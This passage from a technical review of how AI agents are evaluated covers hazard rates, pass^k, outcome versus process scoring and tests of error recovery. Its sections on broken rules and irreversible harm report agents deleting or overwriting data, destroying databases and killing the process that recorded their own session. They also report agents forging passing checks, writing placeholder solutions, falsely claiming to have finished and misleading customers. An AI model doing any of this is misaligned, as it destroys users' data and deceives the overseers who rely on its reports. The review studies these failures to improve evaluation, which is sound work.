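The three-state model assumes that a contaminated run is equally likely to fail at every step. But the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in varied widely in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs. The two came at the same step in 39.1% of the runs. In 43.9%, the agent had at least three steps before lock-in, including about 20% (239 runs) in which it had more than ten.

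These figures imply that the chance of lock-in was 39% immediately, about 15% per step over the next two steps, and about 9% per step after that, so a constant rate would fit poorly. Some errors, such as deleting a file without a copy, were probably fatal at once, while others left much more time for a repair. This is a good reason to give different kinds of error different rates. However, the figures leave out successful runs, so they can't be used to calculate the loss rate for all mistakes.

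*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) divides the contaminated state by the kind of error that caused it. The software that executes a tool call catches a syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, but a semantic error, such as a valid command aimed at the wrong file, runs without being flagged. Each kind has its own repair rate. In this model, a contaminated run continues, but the agent's chance of making the next call correctly falls by a proportion called severity.

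Severity and repair can be hard to estimate separately. If contamination lowers accuracy by 10% overall, half of the runs might be contaminated with a severity of 20%, or a fifth of them with a severity of 50%. Slow repair of minor errors can thus lower accuracy as much as fast repair of serious ones. The paper therefore reports the correlation between the estimates of severity and repair. A high correlation would mean that the two can't be estimated separately from the data, even if the model fits well.

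Researchers can also test the Markov assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) groups the steps of recorded runs into states and estimates how often an agent moves from each state to the others, to success or to failure. It then compares this Markov chain with one whose next state also depends on the state before the current one. If the second chain fits clearly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, the first omits relevant history. Another test compares the predicted and actual number of steps before success, which can reveal rates that change during a run.

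Tran-Truong and Le's chain predicted success rates over time to within about 5 percentage points on data not used to fit it. That is encouraging, but the data came from controlled simulations of seven agent frameworks. They left tests on real software runs from SWE-bench to future work, so their results don't show whether a simple chain describes those runs well.

### What time horizons say about repair

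METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If the hazard rate is constant, Ord's formula gives the ratio between them as

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes on METR's original suite. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to what a constant hazard rate predicts, given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 later had horizons of 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, a ratio of 0.09. METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, so the low ratio means that the curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. It shows more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones than a constant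 hazard rate predicts.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. He had been persuaded by a new analysis that used the Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t / c)^k).

The constant c sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard rate stays constant (k = 1), rises (k > 1) or falls (k < 1) over time. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. A k of 0.6 implies a horizon ratio of about 0.15.

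A falling hazard rate may mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps because they repair early mistakes or come to understand the task, but the same curve can also appear if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that, for a particular agent, 40% of tasks at every length have a half-life of 30 minutes and 60% have a half-life of 18 hours. The hazard rate is constant within every task. The agent's 80% horizon is then about 28 minutes and its 50% horizon about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's.

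Most failures on short tasks in this example come from the difficult group. On tasks of several hours, the agent almost always fails in the difficult group, so nearly all its successes come from the easier group, where it rarely fails. The pooled curve flattens even though the agent hasn't become better at avoiding or repairing mistakes. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also noted that pooling people of different ability could explain why human success rates fall more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts.

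Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a more general result. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Whenever β is 1 or less, which is the same as a horizon ratio of 0.25 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates produces exactly that curve. Other mixtures produce it with hazard rates that rise within every task. So even a perfectly measured horizon curve can't show that the hazard rate falls during a task.

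#### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on each task helps show how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, the chance that both runs pass equals the chance that a single run passes. If the tasks are all equally hard and the runs are independent, the chance that both pass is the square of the single-run chance. Real results usually fall between these two values, and they are closer to the first when the tasks vary more.

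Ruiqi Zhao uses this to estimate k within tasks. In his model, each task has its own difficulty, and the chance that two runs of length t both pass is

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

With a constant hazard rate, k is 1 and S₂(t) equals S(2t), so passing the same task twice is as likely as passing once on a task twice as long. The hazard rate falls within tasks if the equivalent single task is more than twice as long, and rises if it is less than twice as long.

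In METR's data, no model's repeated runs gave statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. For the five strongest models in the original release, the estimates suggested a rising rate. The evidence is less consistent in the later release, TH1.1. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs from different batches for the most careful comparison, and three of those five showed a rising rate. When the analysis included only tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, none of the ten showed a rising rate.

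The result depends on strong assumptions. Repeated runs must be independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account, but runs launched together might share a faulty server or produce nearly identical output. Their results would then agree more often than those of independent runs, which makes the hazard rate appear to rise. Comparing runs from different batches reduces this problem but doesn't correct for causes that affect every batch. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length.

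Even if the estimates are right, the hazard rate could be rising either because mistakes build up during a run or because the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them. Choosing between these explanations requires assuming that a four-hour task behaves like the first four hours of an eight-hour one, which METR's data can't test. Ruiqi Zhao suggests repeatedly running agents on the same task, cut off at several lengths, which would show directly whether they become more likely to fail as they work.

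## What a pass/fail score hides and when it is enough

Pass rates, half-lives and time horizons all rely on whether each run passed its outcome check. A pass doesn't show what the run cost, whether the agent left a mistake in its work, whether it did damage or faked the result, or whether it would succeed again. This information is unnecessary for some uses but more important than the pass for others.

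### Cost and broken rules

A pass/fail score counts a success after 20 turns the same as one after three. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times on each customer-service task in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. On the retail tasks, GPT-5 took about 124 seconds on average, more than four times as long as either of the others, although all three used between 24 and 28 turns. GPT-5 also passed more often, but readers can't judge from the pass rate alone whether the extra successes were worth the extra time.

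In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, divided by the number of successes. If an agent costs $1.00 per run and passes half the time, each success costs $2.00. An agent that costs $1.50 per run but passes 90% of the time costs less per success, about $1.67.

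Cao and colleagues also looked for successes in which the agent broke a rule or misled the customer. GPT-5 judged each run using the company's written policy and the expected solution. A success counted as "corrupt" if the agent broke the policy, misstated it, reported false data, claimed an action it hadn't taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

| Model and task | Passed | Passed without a violation | Successes with a violation |
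|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral Large 3 passed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but it passed fewer without a violation. The team read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes, meaning runs that passed despite a violation, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Because the team checked only flagged runs, the check can't show how many violations the judge missed.

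These percentages count broken rules, whether or not they did any harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect score on τ²-Bench. In one common violation, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. For example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, so the customer lost nothing, but the same habit could produce a wrong refund on a harder sum.

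### Irreversible harm and faked results

Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs for unsafe actions, including those that passed. They found candidates with a keyword search, then had a model judge assess each one after reading the whole run. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19 cases), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

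The 65 actions come from both failed and successful runs. Of the roughly 1,151 solved runs, one judge found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 (0.3%) and another found one in 14 (1.2%). These runs were on benchmark tasks, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

Such an action can look sensible at the time. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment had just received the message "No space left on device", and clearing a large directory is a normal way to free space. But the agent didn't find out what the directory held or whether another copy existed. The run presumably passed because the check covered only the build. In another solved run, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session.

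Ordinary mistake labels miss many of these actions. Annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe steps as correct, probably because destroying data doesn't always lead away from a solution. Rahman and colleagues also report that a keyword search alone would miss 77% of the unsafe actions. But their method uses a keyword search to propose candidates, so this figure is hard to explain unless the judge found many more while reading the runs. Either way, finding most of the unsafe actions requires reading whole runs.

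Some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did this mostly in open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic test would expose the faking. Rahman and colleagues noticed this pattern among mistakes that fitted none of their categories. There were only 48 such mistakes among the nearly 7,000 classified, so faking was probably uncommon in these runs.

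An annotator can easily mistake a forged check for a repair, because in both cases a test fails, the agent changes something, and the test then passes. To tell them apart, the annotator has to look at whether the agent changed the faulty work or the test.

### The case for scoring only the outcome

An outcome check grades only the result, so an agent can pass by solving a task in a way the test's designers never considered. It can also explore, follow a bad lead and mistype a path without lowering its score. A process score requires a definition of a good run, and the people who wrote that definition may have had only one route in mind.

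An outcome check such as a test suite also takes little or no human time to run, and it normally gives the same verdict on the same result. By contrast, Wang and colleagues employed seven experts to annotate 2,790 research runs. Each expert spent more than 300 hours on the work, which averages at least 45 minutes per run, even with models drafting the labels.

These advantages depend on the outcome check, which can fail a valid solution or credit an agent for work it didn't do. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks in which a legitimate alternative solution failed because the expected database state allowed only one. They also found accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action.

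### The case for scoring the process, and the weakness of the scorers

A process score can reveal harm, unsupported claims and broken rules that an outcome check doesn't cover. It also helps developers find what to fix, since agents with the same pass rate can need different improvements.

The main objection is that human annotation is slow and model judges are unreliable at finding mistakes in long runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in runs that contained one. The best judge found the exact step in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the command-line runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best results rose to 48.7% and 54.2%, so the judges often found roughly the right part of the run.

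The same judges also had to decide whether a run had gone wrong at all. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really had, and recall is the share of bad runs that the judge flagged. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table compares GPT-5.5 with a rule that flags every run without reading it.

| | Software runs | Command-line runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs in the benchmark | 306 of 600 | 541 of 721 |
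| GPT-5.5, precision | 60.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5, recall | 82.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5, F1 | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| Flag every run, precision | 51.0% | 75.0% |
| Flag every run, F1 | 67.5% | 85.7% |

GPT-5.5 barely beats the rule. Its figures imply that it flagged about 55% of the good software runs and 80% of the good command-line runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem on software, missing about two-thirds of the bad runs. Wang and colleagues warn that a model reading a full run may mistake harmless exploration for an error, which an outcome check avoids.

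Cao and colleagues had much better results from their judge, at least on the violations it flagged. Their judge compared the run with a written policy and the expected solution, whereas the judges in the other study had to identify which of about 30 steps first went wrong without such references. Model judges are therefore more promising for checking specific rules, such as whether the agent confirmed a payment before making it, than for finding mistakes in general.

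A specialised scorer may also do better than a general model. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels and used it to choose between several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 75.6% to 78.0%. Scout chose by estimating whether each run was correct, so the gains aren't evidence that it can explain where a run went wrong.

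For now, the safest approach is to apply the outcome check to every run and have people label a random sample. A model judge can flag more runs for people to read, but its flags shouldn't be used to count mistakes.

### What repeated runs add

A single pass may be luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only a single-attempt pass rate, often from one run per task. Running each task several times allows two further measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the estimates are

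pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The estimates for all tasks are then averaged.

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times and passes four. Of the 10 ways to choose three of those attempts, four contain only passes, so pass^3 is 40%. All 10 choices contain at least one pass, so pass@3 is 100%.

Pass^k can distinguish agents with the same pass rate. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and never passes the rest has a pass rate and a pass^3 of 50%. An agent with an even chance on every task also has a pass rate of 50%, but its pass^3 is only 12.5%. A user who needs the same job done every night would prefer the first agent, while one who can try three times and recognise a good result would prefer the second, whose pass@3 is 87.5%.

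The same contrast appears in current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by single-attempt pass rate, at 58.31%, but second by pass^20, at 46.89%, behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.53%. Kimi-K3 passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.60%.

Estimates of pass^k for a single task can be very noisy when k is close to n, the number of attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 8 of 10 attempts, for a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied. If the agent's true pass rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. With nine passes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, as does making many more attempts than k.

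Repeated runs also help researchers study repair. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. Runs of the tasks it solves only sometimes are worth reading closely, because a passing run and a failing run may contain the same mistake and differ only in whether the agent repaired it.

Detecting a small difference in pass rate takes many repeats. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) ran two small models 16 times each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The models averaged 21.1% and 20.2%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points each. That makes the standard error of the difference about 0.9 points, as large as the difference itself, so even 16 repeats don't clearly show which model is better.

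However, repeating a task cannot reveal a mistake that the outcome check always misses. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, but passed all four without a violation on only 24%. The pass threshold also matters when a check gives partial marks. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a run passed if it scored at least 0.75. Small changes to that threshold hardly affected the ranking of models by Pass^3, but raising it to 0.90 lowered the correlation with the original ranking to 0.74 (1 would mean the same order).

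The formulas also assume that each attempt starts from the same state. If an agent deletes a database in its first attempt and nobody restores it, the agent faces a different task in later attempts.

### Whether training on outcomes reinforces mistakes

Developers also use pass/fail scores to train agents. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Every action in an attempt usually gets the same credit, so training reinforces a mistake in a successful run as much as its repair.

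*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) describes this problem and its opposite. Training reinforces the mistakes in a successful run that does better than the other attempts, but discourages the steps that repaired mistakes in a long successful run that does worse than the others. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adds that in a failed run, even a retry that worked receives negative credit.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodyAgent*, saw what may be the first of these effects. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to control a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. A successful attempt earned 1 point, minus 0.05 for each program that crashed, and most other attempts earned 0 or less. The model made eight attempts from each starting position, and the credit for an attempt was

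advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose seven attempts fail without a crash and earn 0, while the eighth succeeds after three crashes and earns 0.85. The eighth attempt's advantage is (0.85 − 0.106) / 0.301, or about 2.47. Without the crashes it would have earned 1, but its advantage would have been the same, because the average and standard deviation would have risen in proportion to the reward. In this case the penalty for crashing has no effect, and training reinforces the three faulty programs along with the rest of the attempt.

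From round 21 of training, failures involving crashes rose from fewer than five in every 100 test attempts to between 63 and 69. The success rate kept rising for about six rounds, so anyone watching only that figure would have missed the problem. The success rate then fell from 40% to 34% before rising to 84% by round 64, when crash failures had fallen to 14 in 100. Dai and colleagues attribute the recovery to the penalty and several limits on faulty attempts. But these had been in place since the first round, so they don't explain why the crashes spread and then declined. The result comes from a single training run.

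Tian and colleagues tested whether outcome training removes specific mistakes. They returned models to points just before the untrained model had made a known mistake and sampled each model 16 times from there. The untrained model made false claims about tests in 26.7% of samples. A model trained only on outcomes did so in 22.5%, and one rewarded only if it also avoided the mistake did so in 8.1%. Outcome training worked much better against commands that couldn't run, which fell below 1%. But it made printing a binary file as text about five times as likely.

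One plausible explanation is that outcome training removes mistakes that usually make a run fail, but has little effect on mistakes that still allow it to succeed. The comparison doesn't prove this. The two trained models also had different tasks and starting points, so the extra reward may not explain the whole gap between 22.5% and 8.1%.

Reinforcement learning can also improve repair. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a trained model with its untrained version on 191 partial runs that contained a failed tool call. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, versus 27.2% for the untrained one. Training could therefore make an agent better at repairing mistakes but more likely to make some of them.

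Developers can assign credit more precisely than a pass/fail score allows. *RS-Claw-Evolution* describes a method that withholds credit from mistakes in favoured successful runs and blame from repairs in disfavoured ones. In *FC-SWE* (2026), coding agents get a second attempt after a rejected patch. If the second patch passes, only that attempt is rewarded, because rewarding both would teach the agent to write the rejected patch too.

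### When a pass/fail score is enough

A pass rate is enough when the agent's actions are reversible, its steps take little time or money, and the outcome check covers everything the user cares about. An agent that solves programming exercises in a disposable environment, with thorough tests that it can't see or edit, meets all three conditions. A repaired mistake there adds a few seconds to the run, so there is little reason to count it.

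It is easy to overestimate how well a check catches faults. One way to test a check is to submit results with known faults, such as a calendar program that ignores time zones, and see how many pass. Weak checks may be concentrated in a few tasks. In *AgentLens*, 10 of the 47 tasks produced 63.1% of the lucky passes, so improving a few sets of tests could prevent many of them with far less work than reading every run.

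Where any of the conditions fails, the pass rate needs other figures beside it.

| Situation | What to report beside the pass rate |
|---|---|
| The agent can delete data, spend money or contact people | Harmful actions in all runs, and whether each was reversible |
| The check covers only part of the request | Unrepaired mistakes in a sample of successful runs |
| Steps are expensive, or someone is waiting | Cost per success and time per run |
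| The agent will do the same job many times | Pass^k |
| The agent will move to a setting with less feedback | Mistakes, repairs and whether an error message prompted each repair |
| Developers will train on the runs | Mistakes in successful runs, by type |

These figures are best kept separate, because a combined score would let a low cost make up for a deleted database. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends both keeping them separate and setting minimum acceptable results before the test.

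### A sample report

The report below uses invented figures for two agents with the same pass rate. Each agent attempted each of 100 tasks five times, and annotators labelled a random 100 of its 500 runs. For both agents, 70 of the labelled runs were successes.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, 500 runs | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks passed on all five attempts | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Successes with a mistake | 49 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
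| Pass rate after a mistake | 49 of 75 | 21 of 45 |
| Mistakes in successful runs | 70 | 28 |
| Of those, repaired | 64 | 12 |
| Unrepaired, but nothing depended on them | 5 | 4 |
| Unrepaired and still in the result | 1 | 12 |
| Irreversible harmful actions, 500 runs | 0 | 2 |
| Cost per success, including review | $2.00 | $1.43 |

Agent Y left 12 faults in the results of its 70 labelled successes, and Agent X left one. Agent X is also more consistent, though it costs more, partly because it spends extra steps on repairs. Someone who saw only the share of successes with a mistake would choose Agent Y.

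Agent Y's two harmful actions are too few to show that it is more dangerous than Agent X, and the absence of harmful actions in Agent X's runs doesn't show that it is safe. Agent X's true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for zero cases in 500 independent runs is roughly 3/500. The reviewer should read both of Agent Y's cases in full and find out whether a permission limit or a backup would have prevented the damage.

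Agent X is worth the extra 57 cents per success for unattended work with results that are hard to check. Agent Y could be the better choice for drafts that an expert will correct anyway, as long as it has no access to anything it could destroy.

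## How to test whether an agent can really recover

When an agent makes a mistake and still passes, it may have noticed and fixed it, or something else may have led to the pass. The difference matters when the agent moves to tasks without that help. Reading the record of a run can rule out some explanations. Deciding among the rest usually requires putting the agent back in the same flawed state, changing one thing and letting it try again.

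### What can look like recovery

| Explanation | Sign in the run | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake was harmless | No later step uses the wrong result | Replay the rest of a correct solution with the mistake left in place |
| The environment announced it | An error message or failing test comes just before the correction | Restart from the same state with the message removed or made vaguer |
| The scaffold undid it | A file or page returns to its earlier state without any action by the agent | Restart with automatic retries and rollback switched off |
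| Blind retries worked | The agent repeats the same action until it succeeds | Restart with an error that repetition can't clear |
| The outcome check was lenient | The faulty result is still there at the end | Compare the whole final state with the expected one |
| Luck | Nothing in the run explains why the agent made the correction | Restart many times from the same state |

In the calendar example, the agent edited the wrong function, and the overnight test exposed the mistake by failing. An evaluator could find out how much the agent needed that test by removing it from the test suite and restarting the agent just after the edit. An agent that reproduces the reported bug for itself would still catch the mistake, but one that just runs whatever tests it finds and submits the change would miss it. Responding well to error messages is useful, but it doesn't help with mistakes that produce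 no message.

Scaffolds can help repair an agent's mistake without leaving an obvious trace. For example, a scaffold might reject an edit that breaks a file's syntax and restore the previous version. The log then contains a faulty edit followed by a valid file, although the agent did nothing to fix it. Logging the scaffold's actions separately from the agent's prevents the agent from being credited with the repair.

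Retrying can be the right response, such as after a server timeout, but repeating an action that can't work is a bad sign. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. For eight of the nine, runs in which the agent repeated a failed action unchanged scored 11 to 36 points lower, out of 100, than the same model's other runs. Runs in which the agent looked up the correct value tended to score higher. Hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the low scores, so this comparison can't show how much the repetition itself lowered scores.

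### Noticing a mistake doesn't guarantee a repair

Rahman and colleagues had a model judge read the agent's reasoning after its first mistake and record whether the agent ever acknowledged that something was wrong. Software agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of the runs that contained one, yet passed 72% of those runs. Command-line agents usually noticed the mistake but passed only 19%.

Based on the other figures, command-line agents noticed their mistakes roughly three-quarters of the time. Agents never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of the 1,122 runs that had one, or about 432 runs. About 197 of those were software runs, which leaves about 235 among the other 863 runs, nearly all of which were command-line runs.

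Within each kind of task, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to the pass rate. Software agents passed 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed, and command-line agents passed 18% of the time when they had and 16% when they hadn't. No mix of 18% and 16% can average to the overall command-line rate of 19%, so these figures may cover a slightly different set of runs. Combining the two kinds of task would be very misleading. At these rates, agents that noticed their mistake would pass about 23% of the time and agents that didn't about 44%, because most of the noticing happened in command-line work, where agents rarely recovered.

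Noticing a mistake may still help an agent fix it. The judge looked for an acknowledgement in the agent's reasoning, so an agent that corrected itself without comment counted as having missed the mistake. Even in ReInBench, where Duan and colleagues counted corrective behaviour as recognition, 172 of the 725 repairs showed no recognition. Serious mistakes may also be easier to notice and harder to fix, which would hide any benefit of noticing. An experiment could separate the effect of noticing from that of severity by telling the agent about its mistake in some restarts but not in others.

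Rahman and colleagues report that agents caught a mistake unprompted in about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. It isn't clear whether this is a share of all runs with a mistake or only of those without an error message. The second would be the fairer measure, because an agent that has already seen an error message can't find the mistake unprompted.

Better feedback may explain why software agents recover more often, as Rahman and colleagues suggest, but the tasks also differ in what they require and in how easily an agent can undo a wrong step. To show that feedback makes the difference, researchers would need to vary how much of it agents get on the same task.

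### The same tasks don't give models the same mistakes

Comparing models on the same tasks removes the bias that comes from differences in task difficulty. On the desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Duan and colleagues point out that easier tasks therefore don't fully explain Sonnet 4.5's advantage over the older Claude model.

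However, each model was repairing its own errors. Across the desktop set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1.9 errors per run and Sonnet 4.5 made 1.0. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extra errors were mostly hard to undo, its repair rate would be lower even if both models were equally good at repairing any given error. Starting both models from the same flawed states would show whether one is better at repair.

A single run per task also leaves a lot to chance. Duan and colleagues looked at the shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors. All three models did so on only 7.8% of these tasks, and only one model did so on 52.9%. This could mean that the models are good at different tasks, but luck alone could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose each model has a 40% chance of repairing everything on every task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

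1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

If an agent has a 40% chance of success on each of three independent runs, at least one run succeeds on 78.4% of tasks. Among those tasks, all three runs succeed on 8.2% (0.4³ / 0.784), and exactly one succeeds on 55.1% (3 × 0.4 × 0.6² / 0.784). Repeated runs would show whether a model reliably repairs its errors on particular tasks.

### What documentation changes

Pysklo and colleagues varied what the agent was told and kept the tasks the same. In one condition, the agent received only the service's name and address and had to discover how to use it. In another, it also received the service's documentation. A model judge labelled the errors in 4,032 runs. The recovery rate appears to be, among runs with a given kind of error, the share that passed.

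Documentation raised the recovery rate by 21.3 percentage points for parameter errors, such as a missing field or an invalid value, and by 20.8 points for reasoning failures. Execution errors, such as faulty code, had the highest recovery rate, at 54.8% with documentation. No run passed after the agent chose the wrong endpoint (the service operation to call).

The 21.3-point difference may not all reflect better repair, because documentation also prevented errors and so changed which runs were compared. Suppose that without documentation, 100 runs contain a parameter error and 30 of them pass. Documentation then prevents the error in 40 of the runs that would have failed. The error remains in 60 runs, of which 30 pass, so the recovery rate rises from 30% to 50% even though the agent repairs no additional errors. To isolate the effect on repair, an evaluator should let the agent make the mistake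 without documentation, then restart it from that point both with and without the documentation.

The experiment does show that some apparent failures to recover are gaps in knowledge. In July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended, Box released operations that let programs manage Hubs, its shared collections of content. Documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks that used Hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to build a hub with a different feature, received an empty response and claimed to have finished. The model used the right operations and passed when it had the documentation. An agent can't repair a mistake if it can't find out what the correct action is, so a fair test should make that information available somewhere.

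### Experiments with planted errors

Error injection places a chosen mistake in a run, so the evaluator knows exactly what went wrong and can give every agent the same problem. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) used it to test agents that call several tools at once. Its 10,626 cases cover 14 types of error. Some cases come from real runs, and the team made the others by inserting an error into a correct run.

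The agent in these tests keeps its plan as a graph, in which each node is a subtask and each arrow shows that one subtask needs another's result. In each round, the agent receives its previous plan and the latest tool results, then writes an assessment of what happened and a new plan. In the easier cases the error occurred in the previous round, while in the harder ones it has already spread through later rounds or there are several errors.

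Guan and colleagues score the new plan's structure, the agent's diagnosis and the quality of its replanning. The diagnosis score includes whether the agent found the root cause and identified the subtasks it affected. The replanning score rewards small changes and efficient completion. For efficiency, a run that fails earns 0 and a successful one earns

min(1, G / T),

where G is the smallest number of rounds needed and T is the number taken. An agent that needs five rounds where four would do earns 0.8.

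The models had similar final success rates, between 89% and 95%, but their average process scores ranged from about 37 to 69 out of 100. This contrast is clear for two models on the harder cases.

| | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Plan structure | 55.2 | 50.4 |
| Diagnosis | 80.8 | 54.6 |
| Replanning | 41.6 | 31.9 |

Both models nearly always finished the task, but GPT-5.2 was far better at explaining what had gone wrong. The high pass rates suggest that agents could often make up for a poor plan in later rounds. In a real system, those rounds would take time and money, and some might have side effects.

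ParaRecover is better at testing whether an agent can diagnose a problem than whether it would notice one unprompted. The agent has to write an assessment in every round, which prompts it to look for problems, while an ordinary agent gets no such prompt after a command appears to succeed. The tools are also simulated, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent can recover from a change to a real file or account.

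Diagnosis scores varied with the type of error. GPT-4o mini scored between 50 and 58 on four kinds of parameter error in the easier cases, but between 34 and 41 when the mistake was in the order or dependencies of the subtasks. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored higher throughout and showed the same pattern. Either model would therefore look better at diagnosis on a test with mostly parameter errors than on one with mostly planning errors.

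### Restarting agents from their own failures

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its test from mistakes that agents made themselves. The researchers ran six agents on long desktop tasks that spanned several applications, such as finding a value in one program and using it in another. They located the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest action that the agent didn't undo and without which the task would still have been solvable.

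The agent restarts either immediately after the root cause or 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later. It receives the history up to that point and gets no warning that anything is wrong. The 2,250 test states come from 619 failed runs. Experts first corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes in these runs, so each history contains a single root cause.

In one of the original runs, Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual order at a restaurant. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and continued anyway. The mistake became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The median error surfaced 17 steps after its root cause, and in 60% of the runs where an error surfaced, it did so only at the final step.

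Agents seldom recovered from these states. GPT-5.5 did best, passing at least once in three attempts from 25.5% of the states 20 steps after the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most errors, 44.0% of those five steps back, but completed none of those tasks. Across all six agents, runs in which the agent recognised the error passed 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. Those two rates are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the chance of passing at least once in three attempts averages only about 7% across agents and starting points. The higher rates may be based on a more lenient definition of passing. Both sets of figures still suggest that recognising an error often isn't enough to recover from it.

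Good performance from a clean start didn't guarantee that an agent would notice its errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of ordinary tasks but recognised at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1% of the tasks and recognised 14.1% to 26.1% of its errors. Because each agent faced its own mistakes, these figures don't show that OpenCUA-72B would notice more errors than Kimi-K3 from the same states.

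The gap between clean and flawed starts also overstates how much the mistakes hurt performance. GPT-5.5 solved 85.0% of the clean-start tasks, but the flawed states come from longer workflows, typically made by joining three of those tasks. They also come only from failed runs, so they over-represent difficult workflows. The missing comparison is how often GPT-5.5 passes the same workflows when it starts just before each mistake.

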